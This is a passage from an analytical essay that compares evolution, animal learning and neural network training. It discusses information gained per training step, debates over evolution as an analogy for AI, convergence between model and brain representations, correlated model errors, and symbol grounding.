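Arthur takes a broader approach and defines "cumulative selection" by three conditions. A system's features must vary, some states must last longer than others, and each state must resemble the one before. Natural selection and gradient descent both qualify, while drift doesn't, because it favours no state over another. The process is powerful because it keeps partial successes. At one guess per second, guessing a particular 23-letter phrase all at once would take about 10²⁵ years. Guessing it one letter at a time, and keeping each correct letter, takes about ten minutes.

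Arthur argues that gradient descent can count as a form of selection even though the slope, not chance, determines each change, just as selective breeding counts as selection even though breeders steer it. The comparison is a little generous, since a breeder has to wait for useful mutations, while gradient descent calculates useful changes.

The proof gives limited support to the claim of ease. If a long series of small improvements leads to complex cognition, gradient descent can follow such a path without mutations or a population. But evolution may have reached the crow's brain partly through recombination, jumps and shifting conditions, and the proof can't show that a path without them exists.

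### Bits per generation and bits per step

Selection and gradient descent also differ in how much information they can gain from each step. Picking one of k equally likely options conveys log₂ k bits. If one in five young survives to breed, and survival depends entirely on genes, selection without sex can gain at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, per generation. At that rate, a hundred million generations would yield enough information to fill about 4 per cent of a genome the size of ours.

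Sex raises the limit, as the physicist David MacKay argued in a 2003 textbook. Suppose 10,000 genes each come in a better and a worse version, and each animal gets one of the two at random. Most animals then have between 4,900 and 5,100 better versions, and the standard deviation is 50. If only the fitter half breeds, the average rises by 0.8 standard deviations, or about 40 better versions, in one generation. Sex then reshuffles the genes in the offspring, so selection can raise the average again.

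Suppose each pretraining step uses 4 million pieces of text, and the network typically gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight. Each piece then carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits that the network didn't predict, for a total of 12 million bits per step. Much of this is unpredictable detail that no network could learn, so a more cautious estimate starts from the finished model. If its 100 billion weights store 2 bits each after a million steps, the network has gained an average of 200,000 bits per step.

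| Process | One step | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| Selection without sex | A generation in which one in five survives | at most 2.3 bits |
| Selection with sex | A generation in which half breed, with 10,000 varying genes | about 40 better gene versions |
| Pretraining | 4 million pieces of text | roughly 200,000 bits, and at most 12 million |
| Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail check | One attempt at a task | at most 1 bit |

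Reinforcement learning, in the last row, is closer to evolution than to pretraining. The result of an attempt gives 1 bit if the model passes half the time, but only 0.08 bits on average if it passes 1 per cent of the time, even if each attempt takes hours. Reinforcement learning can work with so little information because it starts with a model that pretraining has already made capable, much as an animal's learning starts from an evolved brain.

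These are rough estimates, and a generation isn't equivalent to a step of pretraining, since a generation tests millions of whole animals in the real world and a step takes seconds. But the gap is wide enough to support the claim of ease in a way the animal evidence alone can't. If gradient descent learns thousands of times more from each step, it doesn't need as many steps as evolution did.

### Offspring and the next word

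The source of this information also differs. Zador describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward is the number of offspring. An animal gets only one reward in its life, and that reward reflects everything the animal did, along with a great deal of luck. A crow that hides food well but flies into a window before breeding leaves no offspring. The result also depends on rivals, because a trait spreads only if the animals that have it leave more offspring than others of their species.

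Text prediction gives the network a correct answer at every step, and the gradient shows how each weight contributed to the error. Luck plays a much smaller part than in natural selection. The network doesn't have to stay alive to be scored, and its success doesn't require another network's failure.

The targets also reward different knowledge. Natural selection favours a true belief only if it helps an animal survive or breed, which facts about distant stars do not. Predicting text rewards knowledge of whatever people write about, including stars. It also rewards predicting people's mistakes. If most writers on a subject repeat a myth, the network lowers its error by predicting the myth, at least in texts of that kind.

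Neither selection for reproduction nor training to predict the next word directly targets planning or reasoning, so both abilities are by-products. That two such different targets led to them is some evidence that they are easy to arrive at. But the difference counts against the claim that animals and models reason alike, because each target would favour whatever form of reasoning served it best. It also counts against the claim that reasoning comes packaged with animal drives. Hunger and fear make sense as ways to get an animal to do what its reproduction requires, but predicting the next word doesn't require a network to eat or escape. Any kindness or hostility in a model would come from its text and its later training.

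### Does training resemble evolution or a lifetime?

Researchers have proposed both evolution and learning within a lifetime as the natural counterpart of training, and the choice affects what we can learn about AI from animals. If training is like evolution, the fact that evolution produced clever animals several times is directly relevant. If training is like learning within a lifetime, a crow's evolved brain corresponds to something that engineers have to supply before training starts.

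Zador compares training a network to both evolution and learning in animals. A network starts with random weights, so training has to provide what an animal inherits as well as what it learns. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning", the usual term for training on examples with known answers.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, prefers to compare training to an animal's lifetime of learning rather than to evolution. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, which he wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model, compares the genome to the code that engineers write to train a network, evolution to the engineers, and the adult animal to the trained network. Byrnes is arguing against the forecast that an automated search will find the AI, that the search will do most of the design work, and that the result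 will be intelligent without further learning.

One of his arguments is that the Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds but designed their aeroplanes instead of breeding them. He also argues that automated search suits things that take little compute to run but are very complicated, such as a program that recognises trucks. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on a few simple principles, so he thinks people should design them. Evolution had to find its learning algorithm by search because there were no engineers to design one.

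Half of this has held up since then. People did design the learning algorithms behind today's models. But gradient descent found most of what makes the models capable, in weights that researchers still struggle to interpret, and the models do long and difficult jobs with those weights fixed. All three parts of the forecast that Byrnes rejected describe these models fairly well. He could reply that they aren't yet generally intelligent in his sense, because he thinks an intelligent system has to keep updating itself as it works, as people do.

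Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, goes further, arguing that evolution should play no part in forecasts of how fast AI will develop. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect one often point to human history, where civilisation advanced rapidly after a long period of slow biological change.

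Pope explains the take-off by the difference in speed between learning within a lifetime and evolution. Even at two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution makes one per generation. Before culture, nearly everything a brain learned died with it. Once people could pass on even one part in 10,000 through culture, progress became about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI training has no comparable speedup available, because developers don't run billions of learning steps and throw away the results. Pope considers a brain's learning a better guide to AI training than evolution is, though not a perfect one.

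The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out nearly every argument from past cases, since one can always find a difference in mechanism. He also suggested that we would expect something different from AI if human abilities had grown slowly and steadily for millions of years and people had consciously tried to have as many descendants as possible. If so, he argued, what actually happened must also be evidence about AI.

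Pope replied beneath the *Response* that the human take-off is evidence for a general tendency towards sudden leaps only if it would have been unlikely without that tendency. He thinks the two loops and culture made it almost certain anyway. He added that his objection isn't that evolution and AI differ a lot, since brains differ from AI too but share causes with it that have similar effects in both. For instance, brains learn from far less text than GPT-4 needed, so there must be network designs that learn from much less data.

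Mowshowitz is right in principle, because if a slow history would have lowered our expectation of a sudden leap in AI, the fast one has to raise it. But if Pope is right that a slow history was almost impossible, the fast one raises it very little. That depends on his account of the take-off, which is less secure than he suggests. Nobody knows exactly what started human culture. Animals also pass things on without genes, when their young imitate them or live in the dams they built, so the channel that Pope thinks humans opened already existed in part.

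It seems best to choose the comparison one feature at a time:

| | Evolution | An animal's lifetime | Training a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes, and through them wiring rules | Synapses | Weights |
| Starting point | Earlier genomes | An evolved brain | Usually random weights |
| Feedback | Surviving offspring | Constant surprises and rewards | An error for every piece of text, then scores for attempts |
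| What the next one receives | The genome | Whatever it can copy or be taught | All the weights, if the developers choose |

Training a network resembles learning within an animal's lifetime in that both adjust connection strengths and get frequent feedback, but it resembles evolution in that it starts with almost nothing. Neither evolution nor lifetime learning has an equivalent to copying all of a network's weights.

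Octopuses get very little parental care, so not much of their intelligence can come from what earlier octopuses learned. Nearly everything one generation passes to the next has to fit in the genome. The octopus is therefore good evidence that selection can find compact rules for building a capable learner, but much weaker evidence that gradient descent will succeed from random weights, because an octopus never starts with random weights.

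### Zador's forecast

In 2019 Zador used the bottleneck to predict that scaling up existing methods probably wouldn't close the gap between artificial networks and humans or other animals. He wrote that networks couldn't approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense, and were even further from matching simple animals. No machine could build a nest, stalk prey or load a dishwasher. Aeroplanes outdo birds in many ways but can't dive into the water to catch a fish, and he argued that what people call general intelligence is likewise so closely fitted to human abilities that "only a machine structured similarly to a brain can achieve it".

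He also proposed the intelligence of a mouse as the first goal for AI, and expected language and reason to come later. The basic plan of the neocortex is about 100 million years old and our species only a few hundred thousand, so he thought these abilities might be fairly easy to add to a mouse's brain.

Language and reasoning came first instead. Networks reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad six years later. They started from random weights, were never compressed into anything like a genome, and improved largely through the scaling Zador doubted. Physical skills have come more slowly, which is closer to the order of difficulty he had in mind. In September 2025 the company Figure showed a humanoid robot loading a dishwasher.

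Zador seems to have underestimated how much a network unlike a brain could learn, though how much of that learning comes from human writers is a separate question. A defender could say that his forecast hasn't strictly failed, because it was about the full range of human abilities, which no single machine has matched. A defender could also say that today's networks have innate structure, because people designed their architecture and Zador himself counts such design as innate. But the architecture behind language models isn't a copy of any brain circuit, and if every useful design counted as brainlike, no result could have proved the forecast wrong.

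His argument about the benefits of inherited structure is better supported. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 150 million in 20 years, while a model that trains on 15 trillion pieces of text gets roughly 100,000 times as much. An evolved brain can learn a language from far less text than networks without its wiring rules have needed, because selection shaped those rules over hundreds of millions of years.

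## Whether language models trained on human text are an independent case

Crows developed the ability to plan without learning it from apes, whereas language models get nearly everything they learn in pretraining from text that people wrote. It is therefore doubtful that language models are an independent case. If they aren't, their success is weaker evidence than a crow's of how easily an optimising process can reach complex cognition.

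### What models take from people and from each other

Most of what a language model inherits from people is in its training text. People have sorted the world into kinds of things, worked out how to prove theorems and repair programs, and written down the steps. A network that learns to predict this text has to learn the categories and the steps, but it doesn't have to discover them. A training set of 15 trillion tokens is about 80,000 times as large as the human genome, although much of the text is repetitive.

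People also influence models when raters reward answers that people like and engineers keep network designs that do well on tests people chose. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) describes a "sociological bias" in AI research. Developers often try to build systems that reason like humans, so networks could become humanlike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

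Language models are also not independent of one another. Companies use similar network designs, train on much of the same web text, and sometimes train one model on another's output. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists shared architecture, the shared goal of predicting the next word, and similar fine-tuning as reasons for models to answer alike. Two models that learned from the same text in the same way are hardly more separate, when counting independent cases, than chimpanzees and bonobos.

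### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Networks may also agree because they are all learning about the same world. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, and inputs that it treats as similar get similar lists. Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they train on. They named the idea after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects, and photographs and captions are like different shadows of the same objects.

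The lists can't be compared number by number, because each network has its own coordinates. Huh and colleagues therefore compared neighbours. They took pictures with captions, gave the pictures to a vision network and the captions to a language model, and checked whether both networks put the same items close together. Here is an invented example with five items and two neighbours each:

| Item | Nearest two in the vision network | Nearest two in the language model | Share in common |
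|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | raven, black car | raven, swan | 1/2 |
| Raven | crow, black car | crow, swan | 1/2 |
| Swan | white van, crow | crow, raven | 1/2 |
| Black car | white van, crow | white van, crow | 1 |
| White van | black car, swan | black car, swan | 1 |

The average is 0.7, but two networks that picked neighbours at random would score 0.5, because each item has only four possible neighbours.

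The real test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and ten neighbours, so chance agreement was about 0.01. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with the vision networks. The best score was 0.16, so the two networks shared between one and two of every ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was poor agreement or strong agreement blurred by noise. They also compared 78 vision networks with one another, and those that did well on many tasks were more alike than those that did badly.

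They suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also prove that convergence would happen in an idealised world, for networks that learn which things occur together. Such a network makes the similarity of two items match

log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

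up to a constant. If crows appear in 1 per cent of scenes, snow in 10 per cent, and both in 0.5 per cent, they occur together five times as often as they would by chance. If every scene has exactly one picture and one description, counting pictures gives the same ratio as counting descriptions, so a vision network and a language model end up with the same similarities.

The proof requires each picture and each description to capture the whole scene, but real pictures and descriptions capture only part of it. Huh and colleagues ask how an image could convey a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech".

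### What later tests found

Some of the reported convergence came from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that, on some measures, networks that use more numbers to represent each input look more alike even when the numbers are random. Networks with more layers also score higher, because researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Both problems make large networks seem to converge.

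Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, measure the agreement, and repeat this many times. The score that only 5 per cent of shuffles beat becomes the new zero:

corrected score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

With a threshold of 0.6, the 0.7 in the example would shrink to 0.25. After this correction, one widely used measure based on all the similarities at once no longer rose clearly with language ability, and the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

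*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement also extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers joined all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links and counted the links the two networks had in common. More capable models shared more of these links. The trend flattened when the researchers also required the links to match in length, but this test was strict. On its middle setting, a link whose length differed by only 1 per cent between the two networks counted for about a third of a perfect match.

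In the most damaging test, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection of pictures from 1,024 to 15 million, and agreement between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two networks of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. In the small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. Among millions, it might be a car in the same pose for a vision network and a caption about the same make for a language model. Longer captions helped only up to a point, so the gap wasn't just due to missing detail. Among recent language models, those with higher scores on reasoning tests no longer agreed more with vision networks.

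Vision networks and language models still agreed on broad categories. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow in step with the collection, the score stayed steady. This agreement could reflect real differences in the world, such as those between cars and birds. But it may also come partly from people, who chose what to photograph and which words to put beneath it. Koepke and colleagues say this much agreement is to be expected from overlapping internet data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the possibility that some of the alignment is a spurious correlation.

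### Language models and human brains

Researchers have also compared language models with brains by using a scanner or electrodes to record people's brain activity while they read or listen to a text, and running a language model on the same text. For each place in the brain, they then look for a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers that predicts the activity there, and test it on recordings they had set aside.

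In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well 43 language models could predict recorded brain activity. In one set of recordings, GPT2-XL accounted for all the activity that any model could be expected to explain, given the noise. Even models with random weights did surprisingly well. Many people took the results as a sign that brains and language models work alike.

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, traced much of the result to how Schrimpf's group had divided its data. Brain activity changes slowly, so recordings made a few seconds apart are similar whatever the person is reading. The group had shuffled the data, which put sentences from the same passage into both the training set and the test set. A program could then score well just by predicting similar brain activity for neighbouring moments.

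To show this, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that did only that and contained no information about language. It predicted the brain recordings about as well as GPT2-XL or better. It also accounted for over 80 per cent of what GPT2-XL explained in one dataset, over half in another and nearly all in a third. When they held out whole passages instead, the new model scored zero, while GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed above zero.

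Dividing the data fairly doesn't remove every problem. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of one of these datasets, found that sentence length and position in the passage fully explained the success of GPT2-XL with random weights. The 2026 study also found that the position of words and the rate at which they arrive do about as well as trained models, though it notes that many other studies avoid these mistakes.

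Some of the resemblance seems to be real. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* found that larger models better matched recordings from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients listening to a podcast. But AlKhamissi (2025) found that the match tracked a model's ability to predict text closely only during early training, up to about 2 billion tokens, and less closely after that.

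For the question of independence, the most useful study is one that varied the language. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, used scans of 112 people who heard *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. Two of their models had the same architecture and size but had learned mostly from different languages. The scores are correlations between predicted and actual activity, as a share of the best that the noise allows:

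| Model | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B (about 90% English text) | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B (about 55% Chinese text) | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R Large (multilingual) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The story and the world it describes are the same in every language. If models resembled brains only because both had learned the structure of that world, the text a model trained on shouldn't determine whose brain it matches best. The study covers only three languages, and a different institution scanned the speakers of each, so some of the difference could come from the scanners. But scanner differences wouldn't easily explain why the two models show opposite patterns on the same recordings. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* supports the same conclusion, since it found the resemblance only in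 models trained on human language.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Biologists often distinguish inheritance from convergence by looking at features that have no use. Humans and chimpanzees both carry a broken copy of the gene for making vitamin C. Selection could favour a good eye many times, but the same gene is unlikely to have broken in similar ways twice, so the shared damage points to a common ancestor. Similarly, models would be expected to agree on a correct answer whether they learned from the world or from shared sources, but their agreement on a wrong answer needs more explanation.

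Language models tend to agree on wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

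This allows a rough estimate of how many separate cases the models amount to. Suppose that two wrong models give the same answer for a shared reason with probability c, and otherwise guess. In the first set, c + (1 − c)/3 = 0.6, so c is 0.4. Statisticians treat n equally correlated measurements as equivalent to

n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent ones. The 71 models then count as about 2.4, and the 349 models in the second set as about 2.9. Felsenstein's 40 simulated species likewise counted as about three.

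The estimate probably understates how independent the models are. Some wrong answers are tempting, and two people who had never met would also agree on them more often than chance. The questions come from MMLU and its successors, and researchers have found mistakes in MMLU's answer key. When the key is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error. This could also partly explain why accurate models agree more. But even after a generous correction, the 349 models wouldn't count as 349 independent cases, and none of this shows that the models are independent of the people who wrote their training text.

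Models also give similar answers to open-ended questions, which have no wrong answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 requests, such as writing a motto or an advertisement. They scored the similarity of the answers on a scale where unrelated texts get between 0.1 and 0.2 and identical texts get 1. Answers from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by companies in different countries, both began a description of a phone case with "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on other models' output as possible causes, but couldn't check because the companies keep their training details secret.

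Jiang and colleagues' best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the request with 15 newer models from three companies in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, and 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers compared time to a river. However, they found that time produced less varied answers than most other topics they tried. They also noted that two answers to the same request will look similar even if their ideas differ. Between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but Jiang and colleagues hadn't measured how similar people's answers would be.

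Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave 102 people and 22 models standard tests of creativity, such as thinking of unusual uses for a fork. For the statistical tests they used seven models, each from a different company. Individually, the models did at least as well as people, but their answers were much more similar to one another than people's were. Asking the models to be more creative helped only slightly.

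Language models and people both compare time to a river, which is good evidence of a common source, much as a broken gene shared by two species is good evidence of common ancestry. Nothing about time requires the comparison, and people had been making it for thousands of years before there were models to copy them.

### Networks that learned without human text

Networks that never saw human solutions would provide better evidence on independence. The classic example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Its predecessor, DeepMind's AlphaGo, first learned from human games and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A year later, AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and only the rules, played against itself, and after three days beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none. AlphaZero then extended the method to chess and shogi.

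These programs' knowledge partly matches human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered some of the standard corner sequences that Go masters had worked out over centuries, and later came to prefer others that were new to them. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found human chess concepts, such as king safety, in AlphaZero's internal numbers. Lisa Schut and colleagues then looked for concepts in AlphaZero that don't appear in human games, and four grandmasters got better at related puzzles after studying examples. Since AlphaZero saw no human games, the overlap must come mostly from chess itself, though the game also allows ideas that people had missed.

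AlphaZero plans, but in a world with a few exact rules, and people gave it both the rules and the procedure for searching through moves. It can't use a tool or apply what it learned in chess to a new problem. It shows that a network can learn some human concepts without human examples, but not that it can develop complex cognition that way.

Vision networks trained on images alone are a looser control. Some are trained without captions or labels, yet their agreement with language models is well above chance. Huh and colleagues found more agreement in CLIP, a family of vision networks trained with captions, so human language increases the agreement but doesn't account for all of it. The early layers of many vision networks also respond to edges at particular angles, as do cells in animals' visual systems. Photographers choose their subjects, but that choice can hardly explain why objects have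 edges. Even in vision, the resemblance is limited. *Only Brains Align with Brains* reports that highly ranked networks often fail to reproduce patterns of similarity between brain regions that are stable across people.

Developers of several recent language models have reduced their use of human data, but mostly in the later stages of training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason by reinforcement learning, without human examples of reasoning. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. A method called Absolute Zero, from the same year, has a model set its own programming tasks and check the answers by running the code. Both started with a model already trained on an enormous amount of human text, so neither is a clean test. A cleaner experiment from 2024 trained small networks on patterns produced by simple mathematical rules.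 Networks trained on more complex patterns later did better at simple reasoning tasks and at predicting chess moves. This is weak evidence that some useful machinery can come from data no mind produced, and the tasks were much simpler than the planning ravens can do.

### The world or a common source

Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, make the strongest case that brains and networks are similar because of the world they model. Vision networks can predict the activity of neurons in monkeys, although evolution and gradient descent work very differently. Dittrich and Kinne argue that brains and networks both have to predict a changing world with limited resources, which favours the same solutions. For example, a network might learn to recognise cows by the grass around them, but it would then have to store each cow on a beach or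 in a barn as a separate exception. As the exceptions pile up, learning the shape of a cow takes fewer resources than storing them all.

They acknowledge the rival explanation that brains and networks match because they get similar images, do similar tasks and have similar designs. To test this, they propose keeping the data and architecture the same, varying the range of conditions a network trains under, and checking whether its match with brains improves by more than its accuracy would predict. They mostly have image data in mind. The rival explanation is much stronger for language models, because human brains not only receive similar text but also produced the text the models train on.

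Both explanations are probably right about different things. The structure of the world can explain edges, broad categories and correct mathematics, which any capable learner would have reason to find. A common source better explains the river, the advertising phrases and the way a model's match with brains depends on the language of its training text.

A defender of independence can also point out that text contains the results of human thinking but not the machinery that produced them. Nobody wrote down which weights a network needs to follow an argument, so gradient descent had to find them, and they can work on problems that aren't in the text, such as new Olympiad questions. This is a good reply, and it suggests that language models, like parrots, are a partly independent case, because the machinery is largely the product of training but much of what it works with comes from people.

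The dependence therefore weakens the claim of ease, because training had help that evolution did not have from people who had already solved many of the problems and explained how. The claim of likeness may well be true of language models, since learning from people makes a model more likely to resemble them. But that resemblance would be inherited, so it would give no reason to expect the same of a network that had learned from something else. The claim of packaging has a similar problem, since a model can learn from text how people talk about their feelings.

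### What an independent artificial case would require

No artificial network can be entirely independent, because people build it. For the claim of ease, what matters is how much of the solution they put in. A convincing case would meet at least these conditions:

- Its data come from sensors or a simulated world, with no text, captions or output from other models.
- Its rewards depend on what happens in that world, not on whether people like its behaviour.
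- Its designers don't choose the architecture by how humanlike the results are.
- It shows the full range of complex cognition, and not only within one game.

A second network would count as another case only if its data and design were different too.

The hide-and-seek agents come closer to meeting the four conditions than any language model does, because they learned without human text or raters, but their skills were specific to one game. A network that met all four would provide the first score for complex cognition in a non-neuronal substrate that didn't depend heavily on human brains.

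## What language models without senses know about the sensed world

A crow that pulls on a string sees the food rise, and if the string slips it can try a different grip. Every clever animal learns this way, by acting with its body and sensing what happens next. A language model in pretraining only reads, and its predictions never change what comes next in the text. Complex cognition might be impossible without a body, which would cast doubt on whether a language model could have it at all. Or it might be possible without a body but involve concepts unlike an animal's, which would weaken only the claim that a language model's cognition resembles an animal's.

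### One kitten walks, the other rides

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether an animal has to move itself to learn to use its eyes. They raised kittens in the dark except for three hours a day in a lit carousel that held two kittens. One kitten wore a harness and walked where it liked. The other rode in a carriage on the far side, and a linkage moved it whenever the first kitten moved, so both saw much the same things.

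Held and Hein then put the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked chose the shallow side, while those that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides apart. Held and Hein concluded that an animal must move itself to learn to guide its movements by sight.

*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes one follow-up in which Held's group let each kitten see with one eye while it walked and with the other while it was carried. Each kitten passed the cliff test when using the eye it had walked with, but failed when using the other. The carried kittens' failure therefore wasn't due to a general reluctance to respond to what they saw.

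Other laboratories had trouble repeating the original result, and one group suspected that the carried kittens had failed because they paid less attention. It gave kittens that couldn't walk something interesting to watch, either toy cars racing round a track or a go-cart that they could set moving by lifting their heads. These kittens learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one, while less attentive kittens with similar exposure to light did not. The experiment with separate eyes doesn't rule out this explanation, because a kitten might lose interest whenever it rides. *Where Is the Action in Perception* mentions another possibility, that the carried kittens could see depth but hadn't yet learned to connect what they saw with commands to their legs.

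Experiments on people followed a similar course. Held found that people wearing prisms that shifted their view sideways adapted if they walked around, but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair. Later researchers found adaptation in people who didn't move at all. By the 1970s, most of these researchers had concluded that moving yourself helps adaptation but isn't essential. The kitten results are therefore good evidence that an animal needs informative experience, but weaker evidence that only its own movement can provide it.

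### Harnad's dictionary

A network that learns only from text has even less contact with the world than the carried kitten, which could see the carousel. This raises the question of whether the network's words are about anything. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared the problem to trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone. Each word you look up leads only to more words, never to the things they refer to. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem, the question of how the symbols in a program could have meaning in themselves, and not only for the people who read them.

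Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply Harnad's question to language models, which work with lists of numbers instead of symbols. They point out that researchers use "grounding" for five different things:

| Kind of grounding | What a representation of "dog" connects to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | The look, sound and feel of dogs |
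| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | Stored facts about dogs |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's symbol grounding problem, because the other four kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. Harnad's own solution, which was to tie symbols to sensory images, does this too. A mental image of a dog is another representation, and what makes it about dogs still has to be explained.

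*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for reference. An internal state must carry information about the thing, and some process of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges meet both conditions, since they carry information about edges and were selected because detecting edges was useful. Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models can meet both too. The people who wrote about dogs had seen dogs, so patterns in their writing carry information about dogs, and training that rewards accurate answers preserves the internal states that carry it. Similarly, most people can think about enriched uranium even though they know about it only from others.

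On this view, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. The argument that it isn't sufficient uses a thought experiment about an implant that records everything a person senses and does over a lifetime. A network that learned to predict millions of these recordings would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could require, but it would have only recordings of other people's contact with the world.

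The argument depends on a theory of meaning that not everyone accepts. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but thinks the problem remains unsolved. Even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, shared reference is little evidence of similar concepts, since two minds can both think about dogs but in very different ways. In a 2026 blog post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's content may be partly "alien" because its training and its measures of success are so unlike ours. Sensorimotor grounding may not explain reference, but it could well affect how closely a model's concepts resemble an animal's.

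### How much do you experience a flower by smelling it?

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, measured how closely models' concepts resemble people's. They used two existing collections of ratings. In one, 829 people had rated words on seven features that don't refer directly to the senses, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a thing is. In the other, 3,500 people had rated how much they experience things through six senses and through actions with five parts of the body. About 4,442 words appear in both collections.

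Xu and colleagues gave the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and to Google's PaLM and Gemini. When they asked the model how much it experienced something by touch, it replied that it had no body, so they changed the wording to ask how much "human beings" experience it.

The scores are rank correlations between a model's answers and people's, which are 1 when both put the words in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. GPT-4 scored 0.93 for both pleasantness and concreteness, but 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand and arm. It also scored only 0.64 for excitement, which isn't directly related to the senses. However, people disagree with one another about how exciting words are, so no model could agree closely with all of them.

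To allow for this, Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of features on which they found no evidence that it did worse:

| Features | GPT-3.5 | PaLM | Gemini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory (7) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Sensory (6) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Motor (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

This standard is lenient, because a model that had only learned the average opinion would beat a typical person. Suppose half the variation in each person's ratings is shared with everyone else and half is personal. Two people's ratings then correlate at 0.5, but the average of everyone's ratings correlates with each person's at √0.5, or 0.71. GPT-4's passes are therefore less impressive, and the other three models' failure on every sensory and motor feature is more telling.

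Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for why the models did worst on movement. People may seldom write about which muscles they use, which would leave a gap in the text. Or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body than knowledge of colour does, which would limit what any text could teach. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

Xu and colleagues tested whether training on images as well as text had helped GPT-4 and Gemini. If it had, these models should have improved on their text-only predecessors mainly in features that correlate with vision. In the human ratings, how easily people can imagine a thing correlates strongly with how much they experience it by sight (0.69), while how much they experience it by taste has almost no correlation with sight (0.01). The strength of each feature's correlation with vision accounted for 70 per cent of the variation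 across features in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and for 26 per cent in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. The improvement extended to touch, perhaps because things that look rough usually feel rough.

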